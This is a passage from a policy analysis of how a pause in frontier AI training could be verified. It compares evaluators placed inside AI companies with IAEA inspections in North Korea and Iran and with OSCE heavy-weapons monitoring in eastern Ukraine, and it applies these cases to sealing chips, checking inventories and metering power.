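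The reports would also have to appear much faster than most evaluations do. METR published its acceleration findings a week after the assessment period ended, but its judgement on Anthropic's models as of 15 July came almost four months after that date. A pause as short as OpenAI's in September would be over before such reports appeared. If evaluators published a short statement every week of a pause, rivals would see a missing one as a warning that something had changed.

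### A monitor the company chose

The company decides which evaluators to admit, what they may examine and whether to invite them back. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It accepts no payment for its assessments but uses free access and tokens (credit for running models) from the developers it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. One member of the acceleration team had negotiated with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics argue that METR is too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement.

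Publication rights answer part of this objection. METR contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive subject shortly before the company's planned share offering, even though Anthropic controlled the redactions. METR had also pressed the company earlier in the year, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version (METR 2026). A company that can't veto a report will find it hard to hide a violation its evaluators have already confirmed. But it can still keep them from finding one by refusing a data request or limiting the scope of their review.

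Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is authority, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic lets METR in voluntarily. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, and argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company.

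Six people might manage a narrower task, such as checking whether any large training job ran on a known set of clusters. The company's power to end their access is harder to fix. A pause agreement could require evaluators to announce immediately when they lose access, so that rivals would not mistake their silence for continued compliance. Only a law or a binding contract could force the company to keep admitting them.

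### The White House accord and Amodei's proposed wait

Government pressure already plays some part. Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Its milestones fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, which a company could allow without letting anyone check which training jobs it runs.

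*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers could keep training during that wait with older models as assistants, so it would not be a general pause, which Amodei opposes.

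The wait could still slow development considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. If each model was much stronger than the last and was used to build the next, a 90-day wait would probably have delayed the later ones.

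To verify a wait before researchers use a much stronger model, a monitor would have to establish when the wait began and whether researchers used the model before it ended. METR's assessment recorded the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, but a small research team could start using a model weeks earlier. Evaluators would need inference logs from the model's first day, with enough detail to distinguish safety testing from work on its successor. They would also need a definition of "much stronger" that did not depend on disputed choices of method, such as those that moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9.

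## Nuclear inspectors in North Korea and Iran

Evaluators inside an AI company can stay only as long as the company allows. Treaties back nuclear inspectors' access, yet North Korea expelled them twice and Iran has kept them out of its bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA monitored a freeze of North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 and a suspension of uranium enrichment in Iran from 2003 to 2005. It is now trying to establish whether Iran has again stopped enriching uranium.

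A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that nobody has diverted it from peaceful use.

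### The freeze at Yongbyon

North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single reprocessing of damaged fuel rods, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. But IAEA inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989. North Korea refused to let them inspect two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the treaty.

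The Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States in October 1994, postponed that dispute. North Korea promised to freeze five facilities and eventually dismantle them, in return for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. Four of the facilities were at Yongbyon, north of the capital: a working 5-megawatt reactor, the plant that made its fuel rods, a reprocessing plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, and an unfinished reactor. The fifth was another unfinished reactor, at Taechon.

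IAEA inspectors arrived on 23 November 1994 and within six days confirmed that the three working facilities had shut down and that construction had stopped. The agency then kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously until December 2002, according to its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). They relied mainly on seals attached to equipment throughout the frozen plants. A seal shows whether someone has opened a valve, though it can't stop them from doing so. Video cameras covered some areas. Where North Korea did not allow seals, inspectors visited with 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. At the unfinished reactors, they photographed the construction at the start and compared new photographs with the originals a few times a year.

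The agency was confident that all five facilities had stopped operating or expanding, but GAO found that it was less certain about several smaller points. North Korea briefly ran some machines in the reprocessing plant each month, saying it had to keep them in working order in case the deal collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs but could not rule out others between visits, so the agency proposed sensors to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals. North Korea also said it had made only half the graphite blocks for one of the unfinished reactors, although US officials had expected that reactor to be complete in 1995. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden stock of parts.

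### The plutonium North Korea already had

The freeze did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had produced before 1994. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes the freeze monitoring as only a subset of the work required for full safeguards. The Agreed Framework postponed the rest until a "significant portion" of the new reactors was complete.

Much of the evidence was in the used fuel, whose isotopes show how long and at what power a reactor has run. In May 1994, before the deal, North Korea unloaded the 5-megawatt reactor without letting inspectors select and secure fuel rods for later measurement. The agency called the result irreversible. During the freeze, inspectors confirmed that the stored rods were irradiated fuel, but North Korea did not let them measure the plutonium inside. It also refused instruments that would have shown whether anyone was removing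 or altering the liquid waste in the reprocessing plant's tanks.

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, reported in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) that any chance of verifying the original declaration "might be lost" without early agreement on preserving the evidence. Some of the isotopes that held evidence of the reactor's history decayed quickly, so each year of delay made the measurements harder.

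In a statement on its work in 1997, the IAEA reported no sign that any state had diverted material declared and placed under safeguards, but said it still could not verify North Korea's initial declaration. The first finding covered only material under safeguards, so North Korea could still have had material it had not declared.

### Enrichment outside the freeze

The five frozen facilities all belonged to the plutonium programme. In October 2002, the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which North Korea denied. The IAEA wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October to ask about it and received no answer. The IAEA has since reported indications that before 2001 North Korea could produce undeclared uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges need. Inspectors living at Yongbyon could not see such work elsewhere.

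The Agreed Framework froze five named sites in North Korea, and the freeze held for eight years. The agreement also committed North Korea to a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, but it gave inspectors no list of enrichment sites to watch. North Korea could break that ban while keeping the freeze, so the freeze was weak evidence from the start that it had stopped seeking material for a bomb.

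The enrichment dispute ended the deal, and in December 2002 North Korea told the inspectors to remove their seals and cameras and leave. An essay in the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* series estimated that the country could then extract weapons-grade plutonium from the stored rods within perhaps a few months. By late February 2003, satellite images had shown the agency signs of activity at the reactor, but without inspectors it could not verify a restart, according to *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea* (2003).

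### Iran's suspension from 2003 to 2005

In October 2003, Iran told Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and reprocessing. At first it took this to mean only that it would feed no gas into centrifuges, so its workshops kept making parts and assembling machines. In February 2004 it agreed to stop that work as well, but resumed it a few months later. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 restored the wider suspension and extended it to conversion, the step that turns uranium concentrate into gas. Iran asked to keep 20 sets of centrifuge components for research, then dropped the request.

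Each time the suspension's scope changed, inspectors had new places to monitor, because feeding gas into centrifuges, making components and converting uranium took place in different buildings. Inspectors also had broader access than usual, because Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement, from December 2003 to February 2006. The suspension broke down when Iran restarted conversion in August 2005 and enrichment research in January 2006.

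### Iran since June 2025

In February 2021, long before the recent wars, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Since then, they have not known how many centrifuges Iran has.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped inspections the day Israel's bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, but let inspectors return to the Bushehr power plant in late August. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for wider inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November.

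The UN resolutions that the IAEA treats as back in force since September 2025 require Iran to suspend all enrichment, but Iran considers them void. The IAEA therefore has to verify a suspension that Iran does not accept, whereas North Korea had accepted its freeze, at least on paper.

By the end of February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged declared facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had visited none of the damaged ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped work a second time. By June, it had regained access only to Bushehr, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

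By November, the IAEA had visited Bushehr again, but Iran had given it no information about the status of any other facility. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only site inspected since June 2025, although this is true only from 28 February 2026. The agency's February report records earlier inspections in Tehran and elsewhere.

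The November report, which the agency circulated on the 13th, left two major questions open. One was what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Iran could enrich to weapons grade fairly quickly. The agency estimates that the stock was 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency calculated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, about ten times the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one weapon. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium whose location the agency can't verify, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

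Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached the same view, but neither has given the IAEA a location it can inspect.

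Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed the loss of knowledge on the bombing, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran's duties continue. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board meeting on 19 November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites* (Murphy, 2026). The dispute over blame does not change the evidence, but Iran's fear of attack affects whether inspectors will get any. An attacker can use a country's declaration of its nuclear sites as a list of targets, and could use a declaration of its data centres the same way.

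### The agency's wording

The IAEA chooses its verbs carefully. The examples below come from its February 2026 report, and the last column applies this reference's four grades.

| IAEA's wording | What it referred to | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "has verified" | 432.9 kg of 60 per cent enriched uranium before the attacks | Confirmed observation, now out of date |
| "estimate" | 440.9 kg of the same material on 13 June 2025 | Deduction, assuming Iran's information and the operating records were accurate |
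| "can confirm" | No reprocessing under way at two Tehran facilities as of late December 2025 | Confirmed observation for those places and dates |
| "observed" | Regular vehicle activity at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels | Confirmed observation of vehicles only |
| "Iran informed the Agency" | Attacks on the new Isfahan enrichment plant | Unverified claim |
| "does not know" | Whether that plant contains nuclear material | Unknown |

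In the report's best-known sentence, the agency said that it "cannot verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment-related activities". A suspension of "all" activities is hard to confirm because it includes research and development, so a few test centrifuges in a workshop would make the claim false. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching uranium. The agency has neither confirmed nor refuted Iran's claim that it has suspended these activities.

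Small changes between reports also show what the agency could no longer verify. In February, it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities". In June it dropped those words because it had lost access to almost everything else. In February it could also confirm that no reprocessing had been under way at the two Tehran facilities in late December, but in June it could no longer say whether any was. Nobody had reported a violation at either facility. The earlier finding was out of date, and the agency did not extend it to months when inspectors were absent.

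### Limits of satellite images

Satellite images are good evidence of visible physical change, and inspectors can use them without knowing who has been working inside a site. In March 2026, the IAEA used commercial images to identify damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, one of Iran's main enrichment sites, and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab.

Working out what an activity is for is much harder. The vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels might have belonged to repair crews, guards or people moving uranium. The agency knew that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium there, so the traffic justified a request for access. It also saw activity at Natanz and at Fordow, another enrichment site, and said that without access it could not confirm "the nature and purpose of the activities".

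The agency believes more about the stockpile than it has verified. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium remained where it had been before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression rests partly on an image of a truck hauling 18 blue containers into an Isfahan tunnel before the fighting, as summarised in Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium likely stored in Isfahan* (2026). The agency is inferring what the containers held and whether anyone has since removed them by another route.

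North Korea offers a longer test of remote observation. From 2012, the agency saw signs that a reported enrichment plant at Yongbyon was operating, including working cooling units. In August 2021, North Korea removed cooling equipment that served the plant. A monitor relying only on cooling equipment might have concluded that the plant had stopped, but other signs suggested it was still running, possibly with a different cooling system. Satellite searches for data centres have a similar problem, because cooling equipment shows that a building needs to lose heat but not what work produces it.

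### No proof of diversion, no proof of its absence

In November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, for example to make a weapon. The IAEA's statement would be true whether all the uranium was still untouched in a tunnel or somebody had removed part of it. To report diversion, the agency would need positive evidence, such as an unexplained shortage or material at a weapons site. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which published the report's contents, made the same point.

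In 2025, before the war, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of diversion confirmed that the programme was peaceful. The strength of that argument depends on how likely inspectors were to detect any diversion.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has diverted material. If inspectors who would detect 90 per cent of diversions find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If they can't enter the site and have no other way of detecting diversion, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Iran's argument had some force for sites that inspectors visited often, but it has almost none for the bombed sites today.

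The agreements that North Korea and Iran signed let the IAEA's board act when the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board made that finding about North Korea in April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council. It made the same finding about Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. A pause agreement could include a similar rule, so that a government could not avoid a response by withholding evidence from the monitor.

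### Losing and rebuilding continuity of knowledge

To establish continuity of knowledge, an inspector weighs a container of uranium, measures the enrichment and seals the container. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector can rely on the earlier measurements without repeating them. Cameras cover places where operators need to move material, and operators report each movement so that inspectors can update the account. If a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, the account has a gap even if nothing improper happened.

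How long a gap in inspections is tolerable depends on how quickly a violation could matter. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of roughly one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so it tries to check stocks of it monthly. By November 2026, it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

The agency needs a new declaration before it can rebuild the account, so it has asked Iran for a special report on the location and condition of the material. Inspectors would check the report by counting and weighing the containers, measuring the enrichment and inspecting any surviving seals. If they found all 440.9 kg behind intact seals, they could be confident that nobody had diverted it. If 50 kg were missing, they could not determine by weighing alone whether the bombing had scattered it or someone had taken it. Even a full count of the uranium would not show how many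 centrifuges Iran had built since 2021.

In North Korea, inspectors could recover only part of what they had missed. They returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, after more than four years away, and confirmed that the five facilities had shut down again. Most of the fuel plant had corroded and showed no sign of use since 2002, which was good evidence that it had stood idle. But one production line was still running, and inspectors could not estimate how much uranium dioxide it had made in their absence. The operator said that workers had moved two full loads of fuel rods to the reactor. Inspectors had not verified this, but it matched the agency's estimate of the rods remaining, which was based on an old inventory.

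North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, but their last count of fuel rods remained useful. More than a decade later, the IAEA used satellite observations to work out that the reactor's operation after 2009 would have needed more fuel than the rods seen that year could supply. It could not determine where the additional fuel came from.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

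Like nuclear material, chips are physical objects that a monitor can count, mark and seal, and a checked inventory at the start makes later losses easier to notice. But North Korea's fuel plant shows how hard it is to ban one use of equipment while allowing another. During the freeze, workers in one building kept purifying uranium, which was permitted, but did not convert it to uranium dioxide. Inspectors could tell the difference while they were there, but after an absence they could not work out how much uranium had been converted.

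The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when the monitor has to reconstruct past activity. Inspectors can weigh uranium after a gap in access, and used reactor fuel retains a physical record of its irradiation for years. A chip that spent a month training a model is practically indistinguishable from one that spent the month serving customers. Computation leaves logs, saved weights and electricity bills, but the operator can delete the logs and weights. The bills remain available if an independent supplier keeps them, but they show only how much energy was used, not what it was used for.

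Suppose a monitor seals 10,000 H100s, loses access for 17 months and returns to find all of them in place with their seals broken. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the 90-day run calculated earlier. From a full count, the monitor would know that no chips had left but could not set a lower limit on how much training took place. A full count of Iran's enriched uranium would tell inspectors far more of what they need to know, because they fear that someone might divert the uranium itself.

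A trained model is also much easier to hide than uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can account for uranium because a kilogram that leaves one container has to go somewhere else, but developers can copy a model as often as they like, so inspectors who find one copy can't be sure there are no others.

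Checks on chips would have to be more frequent too. If an agreement banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete one in about three days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Monthly visits, which the IAEA considers adequate for uranium close to weapons grade, would leave time for about ten such runs between inspections. The monitor would need instruments that record continuously and keep working after inspectors leave, and it would have to assume that any data missing from the record could never be recovered.

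## The withdrawal of heavy weapons in eastern Ukraine

Monitors in eastern Ukraine had to establish that guns, rocket launchers and tanks had left the front line and had not come back, whereas the inspectors at Yongbyon watched equipment that stayed in place. War began in 2014 between Ukraine and two Russian-backed armed groups, which called themselves the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. That year, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental body that includes both Russia and Ukraine, sent unarmed civilian monitors. They reported publicly, usually every day, until Russia's full-scale invasion ended their work in 2022.

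### What the Minsk package required

The *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements* (The World and Japan Database, 2015), signed in Minsk on 12 February 2015, obliged both sides to pull back their heavy weapons by equal distances. It set a gap of at least 50 km between the two sides' artillery of 100 mm calibre or more, 70 km for most multiple rocket launchers, and 140 km for the heaviest rockets and tactical missiles. The sides had to start by the second day of the ceasefire and finish within 14 days. The OSCE would verify the withdrawal from its first day, using satellites, drones and radar where necessary. In September 2015, an addendum extended the withdrawal to tanks, mortars of up to 120 mm and lighter artillery.

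Ukraine had to measure its withdrawal distances from the actual front, but the armed groups had to measure theirs from a line agreed in September 2014. To decide whether a gun was in breach, a monitor therefore needed to know its position, its type and which side owned it.

### The missing baseline

Soon after the signing, the mission asked the parties what heavy weapons they had, where the weapons were, and the routes and destinations for their withdrawal. According to the OSCE's *Statement by Ertugrul Apakan* (2015), Apakan, the chief monitor, had received none of this information by 24 February and could not effectively verify the withdrawal without it. His monitors had spent five months observing heavy weapons movements, but he drew "a clear distinction" between that and reporting that the weapons were withdrawn and safely stored. In a summary from the same month, the OSCE defined verification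 as testifying that specific weapons "really have been and remain withdrawn".

Each item on the list helped monitors check the withdrawal. Unless a patrol knows how many howitzers a brigade had, counting 12 in a depot doesn't show whether the brigade has withdrawn all of them or a third. Serial numbers show whether the 12 at the next visit are the same ones. Monitors can use the routes to watch the convoys pass and the destination to go back and count the weapons again.

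In a statement carried by the state news agency TASS, Russian officials accused the mission of using missing instructions as an excuse for "evading monitoring". But without a baseline, the mission could have certified the withdrawal only by taking the parties' word for it.

The mission built a partial baseline of its own. Neukirch writes that it never received the information it had asked for but gained access to a number of depots, known as holding areas, and could revisit them. On 16 October 2015, for example, monitors recorded the serial numbers of additional weapons at three Ukrainian holding areas, according to the OSCE. On later visits they could notice if a recorded weapon was missing, but not if a weapon they had never been shown was missing.

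The parties disclosed more about the lighter weapons covered by the addendum. The OSCE reported that on 1 October Ukraine supplied the co-ordinates of some storage sites, and the Luhansk group supplied a timetable, some co-ordinates and a list of tanks with serial numbers. Three days later, according to the OSCE, monitors watched 30 of the group's tanks leave three areas by three routes for two storage sites, all as announced in advance.

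The Special Monitoring Mission (SMM) tightened its rules for heavy weapons. On 16 October it gave the parties its requirements for permanent storage sites and again asked for inventories, and on 9 November it began applying the new standard. Ten days later, its deputy chief, Alexander Hug, said that it had not verified the withdrawal of a single heavy weapon under that standard (Ukraine Crisis Media Center, 2015). On 26 November, Hug said that no party had yet provided a list of its heavy weapons and that storage sites on all sides failed to meet the requirements (Ukraine Crisis Media Center, *SMM notes a "worrisome increase" in ceasefire violations in Eastern Ukraine*, 2015). Ukraine provided its list within days.

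The mission applied the same caution to weapons its monitors could see. The OSCE's daily report for 11 November 2015 describes nine tanks in an area where the Luhansk group could legitimately keep them. The monitors could not get close enough to read the serial numbers and confirm that these were the nine tanks that had left the front, so the mission wrote that it could not verify that the tanks had been withdrawn.

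### One daily report, line by line

The OSCE's daily report for 28 and 29 November 2015 includes most of the situations a monitor can face when verifying a withdrawal. The table lists the report's counts and grades them.

| What the monitors reported | Count | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzers in transit in breach of the withdrawal lines, in government-controlled areas | 4, in two convoys | Confirmed observation of a breach |
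| Heavy weapons present at Ukrainian holding areas | 17 | Confirmed observation for the time of the visit |
| Heavy weapons missing from Ukrainian holding areas | 37, including 17 missing since 12 July | Absence confirmed; whereabouts unknown |
| Mortars missing from a Ukrainian permanent storage site | 4 | Absence confirmed; whereabouts unknown |
| Additional tanks found at that storage site | 9 | Presence confirmed; origin unknown |
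| Holding areas the monitors could not enter | 1, run by the Donetsk group | Refusal confirmed; contents unknown |
| Patrols turned back on the road | 2 | Refusal confirmed; situation beyond the checkpoint unknown |
| Patrols delayed, escorted or admitted on conditions | 3 | Restriction confirmed |

The mission called only the four howitzers a violation of the withdrawal lines. A missing weapon might have gone back to the front or to another depot in the rear. On 2 October, monitors had seen Ukrainian forces moving weapons from holding areas to two nearby sites.

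The mission also recorded the reasons guards gave for restricting access, without endorsing them. Armed men from the Luhansk group insisted on escorting one patrol towards the Russian border "to ensure its safety", then stopped after about 5 km and said they had orders not to let it continue. West of Donetsk, guards turned a patrol back, citing recent shelling, although a man at another checkpoint a few kilometres away had described the area as quiet. At the closed holding area, guards demanded that the monitors sign a logbook and kept them out when they declined.

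The report's opening summary mentions three restrictions, but the list at the end has six. The summary's figure matches the number of outright refusals, all in areas outside government control. Comparing that day with another requires the full list, because the summary's total depends on what the mission chose to count.

All 41 missing weapons were Ukrainian, but the mission reported no inspection of a holding area on the other side that day, so the count does not show that Ukraine was the worse offender. A party that opens its depots gives monitors more chances to find something wrong. The same would happen if one AI company admitted monitors to ten data centres and a rival admitted them to two. A ranking by recorded violations would punish the more open company unless it also showed how much of each company the monitors had seen.

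### Refusals of access

The OSCE (2014) decision that set out the mission's mandate required it to report any restriction on its movement, including refusals of access. The parties later agreed in the addendum that restricting the monitors was itself a violation, so a guard who kept them out of a depot breached the agreement as well as leaving a gap in the evidence.

The OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM’s freedom of movement and other impediments*, which covers January to June 2016, sorts restrictions on monitors into four types. Denial means monitors can't reach a place or follow their planned route. Conditional access means they get in only after accepting an escort, a vehicle search or a similar demand. A delay is a wait longer than is reasonable, and "other impediments" include jamming a drone. The mission recorded 692 restrictions in those six months, 106 of them when monitors tried to check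 weapons sites. In 83 of those cases, the guards denied access altogether.

Some of these refusals kept monitors from seeing weapons. On 17 February 2016, an armed man kept monitors out of a shooting range at Buhaivka, in the Luhansk group's territory. Aerial images the next day showed 12 howitzers there in breach of the withdrawal line. In May, Ukrainian soldiers at Dmytrivka refused monitors entry to a military compound where monitors had seen six banned howitzers a few days earlier.

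The mission went further and wrote that it could "only assume" that any deliberate restriction was meant to conceal something. Its examples show only that some refusals concealed weapons, not what share did. A guard may also turn a patrol away because of mines or because he has no orders. A refusal is a good reason to check the site by other means, as the mission did at Buhaivka, but it doesn't establish what the site contains.

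A count of refusals is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In the first half of 2016, the mission made 253 visits to border areas outside government control and met restrictions on 82 of them. The rate was 41 per cent in the Luhansk region and 18 per cent in the Donetsk region. A year later, according to OSCE's *Restrictions of SMM’s freedom of movement and other impediments* (2017), monitors met 60 restrictions at weapons sites on the government side and 66 elsewhere. The mission had made over three times as many visits on the government side, so a visit elsewhere was more than three times as likely to be restricted. Refusals can also fall simply because monitors request access less often. The mission warned that its total for that half-year would probably have been higher if it had not cut back its patrols after an incident that killed one of its members in April.

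### Leaving and staying away

In mid-November 2015, both sides said they had finished withdrawing the lighter weapons. Hug welcomed this but called verification "an ongoing, open-ended process". Near Zaitseve, his monitors had inspected craters made by 120 mm mortars, a type both sides had promised to withdraw.

Return visits to storage sites that month gave mixed results. On 16 November, monitors found eight listed tanks missing from one of five Ukrainian sites, the OSCE reported. The next day, the weapons at three sites matched the inventory in quantity and serial number, but soldiers at a fourth refused entry to the monitors, who left after waiting 70 minutes, according to the OSCE's daily report for 17 November 2015.

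The OSCE's daily report for 23 November 2015 describes a visit that shows why counting weapons is not enough. One mortar was missing, and four anti-tank guns had serial numbers that did not match the inventory. A count would have revealed the missing mortar but not the mismatched serial numbers. Someone might have replaced the listed guns with others, or a clerk might have copied the numbers wrongly.

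Gaps of this kind can last more than a year. In September 2016, the OSCE still listed 32 howitzers as missing from abandoned Ukrainian holding areas, including six that had been missing since May 2015. When monitors saw weapons in depots that did not meet the OSCE's criteria, it reported that the weapons "could not be verified as withdrawn".

### Chips in storage

Suppose an AI company agrees to remove 10,000 H100s from a data centre and keep them in a warehouse for six months. Before anything moves, the monitor needs a list of serial numbers and rack positions, the dates and routes of the transfer, and the address of the warehouse, and it has to check the list against the racks. If it arrives after the lorries have left, then like the OSCE, it will be able to count what the company shows it but not to say what fraction of the total that is.

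Moving chips to a distant warehouse gives less protection than pulling back artillery. A gun can't hit the front from beyond its range, but a chip can train a model anywhere with enough power, cooling and network capacity. The undertaking therefore has to forbid any use of the chips, and the warehouse should have no electricity supply that could run them. Chips are also harder to spot in transit. OSCE patrols could recognise howitzers on a trailer from the roadside, but 1,250 servers with eight H100s each would travel in ordinary closed lorries.

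A company might be tempted to substitute chips because large data centres accumulate failed and outdated ones. It could put these in the warehouse under the serial numbers of working H100s and keep using the working ones elsewhere. Printed labels are easy to move, but each H100 also holds a unique cryptographic key from the factory, which it can use to sign a random number chosen by the monitor. The monitor could take chips from the warehouse, connect them to its own test bench with no outside network, and compare their signatures with those it collected before the transfer. A dead chip could not sign, so the baseline would have to record which chips had already failed.

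The monitor could test a random sample of the 10,000 chips instead of all of them. If the company had replaced 500, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one substitute. If it had replaced only 100, that chance would fall to about 45 per cent, and the monitor would need to test about 300 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent. The monitor has to choose the sample itself, because a company that picks the crates can avoid the substitutes.

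Between visits, seals on the crates would serve the same purpose as those at Yongbyon. Without them, the company could reinstall the chips after one inspection and return them to the crates before the next. A month of such use could supply up to a third of the compute in the 90-day run calculated earlier. Transport and installation would take up some of that month, and unannounced visits would make this much riskier for the company.

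The monitor also has to keep visiting the old data centre, because the building still has power and cooling, and the company could fill the empty racks with chips that were never on the list. The nine additional tanks at the Ukrainian storage site show why the monitor should record unlisted equipment as carefully as missing equipment. A chip registry under a treaty might show where the extra chips came from.

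If guards turn the monitor away from the warehouse on 31 March, the monitor's report should give the date of the last successful check, the time of the refusal and the reason the company gave. A report that said only "no violation found" would be true but misleading. The agreement should also treat a refusal as a breach, as the Minsk addendum did.

### Recording breaches without stopping them

The most common complaint about this kind of monitoring is that it documents violations without ending them, and the later figures support this. In 2020, five years after the withdrawal deadline, the mission faced almost 850 restrictions on its movement and saw more than 1,800 weapons that should have been withdrawn, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*.

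In OSCE's *Status Report* (2021), the mission answered that its job was to report facts and that it was "up to the sides to stop the fighting". In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Eastern Europe decries restrictions placed on monitors* (2021), Daniela De Ridder, a German politician who was the assembly's special representative on Eastern Europe, called the mission "an invaluable tool" for documenting ceasefire violations and supplying policymakers with data.

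That reply is fair to the monitors, who were unarmed and had no power to punish anyone. But the complaint then applies to the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, staffed by Ukrainian and Russian officers, which the parties had made responsible for acting on the reports. The mission reported that the centre mostly sent letters reminding commanders of the monitors' rights and often seemed to accept restrictions as normal.

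The centre's interventions sometimes worked. In May and June 2016, after a new liaison team had raised cases with it every day, its officers got monitors through on at least 15 occasions. Guards at the Donetsk group's checkpoints also stopped demanding the monitors' passports. The monitors' records gave the officers specific cases to pursue, but pursuing them depended on the governments and commanders whose own forces were blocking the patrols. A pause agreement could avoid this dependence by giving an outside body the power to respond to a refusal within a fixed number of days.

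## Watching a declared data centre through its power supply

If guards keep a monitor out of a data centre, as guards kept OSCE patrols out of depots, the monitor can still measure the electricity going in. Suppose its only instrument is a power meter that it owns, on the supply cable outside the building. The operator can't tamper with the meter and has declared what work runs inside. The monitor can use the total energy to calculate an upper limit on undeclared computation, or it can look for the repeating pattern that training produces in the power draw.

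### Energy and computation

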